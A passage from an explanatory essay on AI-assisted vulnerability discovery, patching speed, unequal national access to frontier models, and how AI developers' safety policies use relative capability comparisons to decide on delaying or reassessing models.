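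Mowshowitz raises other objections in *Claude Mythos #3*. He doesn't think it's safe to assume, as the idea does, that important targets have good defences, that the supply of exploits is limited, and that catching an exploit lets people defend against those who already have it. Shorter-lived exploits could also encourage attacks, because an intelligence agency that might have kept an exploit for years, and perhaps never used it, could decide to use it before it stops working.

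The early evidence on patching is mixed. Anthropic, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and that some volunteer maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. At that point, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the findings. Businesses fixing their own code were much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* concludes that attackers have the advantage today, but that defenders could regain it if they fixed the flaws they discovered quickly enough.

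The autumn attacks fit Chismon's view better than Gloudemans's, because the attackers mostly got in through weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. The attacks don't refute Gloudemans, who was writing about newly found flaws and what might happen over several years.

### Countries without the strongest models

Whether a country is ahead of its attackers depends partly on which models it can use. A country without access to the strongest models still benefits when Project Glasswing's partners fix software that everyone uses, such as a web browser. But nobody abroad is likely to look for flaws in the software that runs its tax system or its hospitals' records. In terms of the table above, the browser has a period in which only defenders have AI, while the tax system may not, because its defenders and the criminals attacking it will both gain the ability when an open-weight model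 catches up.

Even well-connected countries face this problem. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses in British government networks and critical infrastructure. CPO Magazine said it was unclear how Britain would get tools it could use on that scale while the unrestricted versions of Mythos and similar models remained in private testing.

Governments can also lose access to models they rely on for defence. In June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable for 19 days. A foreign government that relied on them would have had no say. Open-weight models avoid this dependence, which strengthens the AI Frontiers argument for having good ones, but they also give attackers the same capabilities.

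Gloudemans thinks a country may be able to tolerate being a little behind, because software has a limited supply of serious flaws and defenders only have to find them fast enough. This seems plausible against criminals who use open-weight models, since the country can use those models too. It is much less reassuring against a hostile state with its own frontier model, because a six-month lag gives the attacker six months to search software that the defenders can't search equally well.

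### When comparisons are the better guide

An absolute threshold can show that a model is dangerous, but a company deciding whether to withhold it also needs to know what withholding it would achieve, which depends on how far ahead the company is. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival can, on its own, delay the arrival of a dangerous ability by at most two months.

Anthropic's policy for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up takes relative capability into account. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. If a careless rival is close behind, it makes no firm commitment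 to delay, though it would strongly consider pausing. Delay by one company gains the least time in this last case, which is also when the public has the most reason to want all the companies to stop.

Comparisons with earlier models help testers decide where to spend their time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company repeats the assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the original case for its safety. This avoids unnecessary testing, provided that the company compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so that small improvements can't add up unnoticed.

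Some dangers are changes in the speed of progress, so no fixed level of ability would capture them. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether progress has reached double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. On the ECI, doubling the current pace would mean 28 points a year instead of 14. The test also requires that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the increase. In July, Anthropic clarified that the test wouldn't be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by the same amount.

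For someone defending a network, the most useful comparison is between the time attackers need to find a way in and the time defenders need to close it. A hospital that installs updates within two months may be safe enough when attackers need a year, but badly exposed when they need five weeks. The hospital can measure how long its updates take without testing any AI model.
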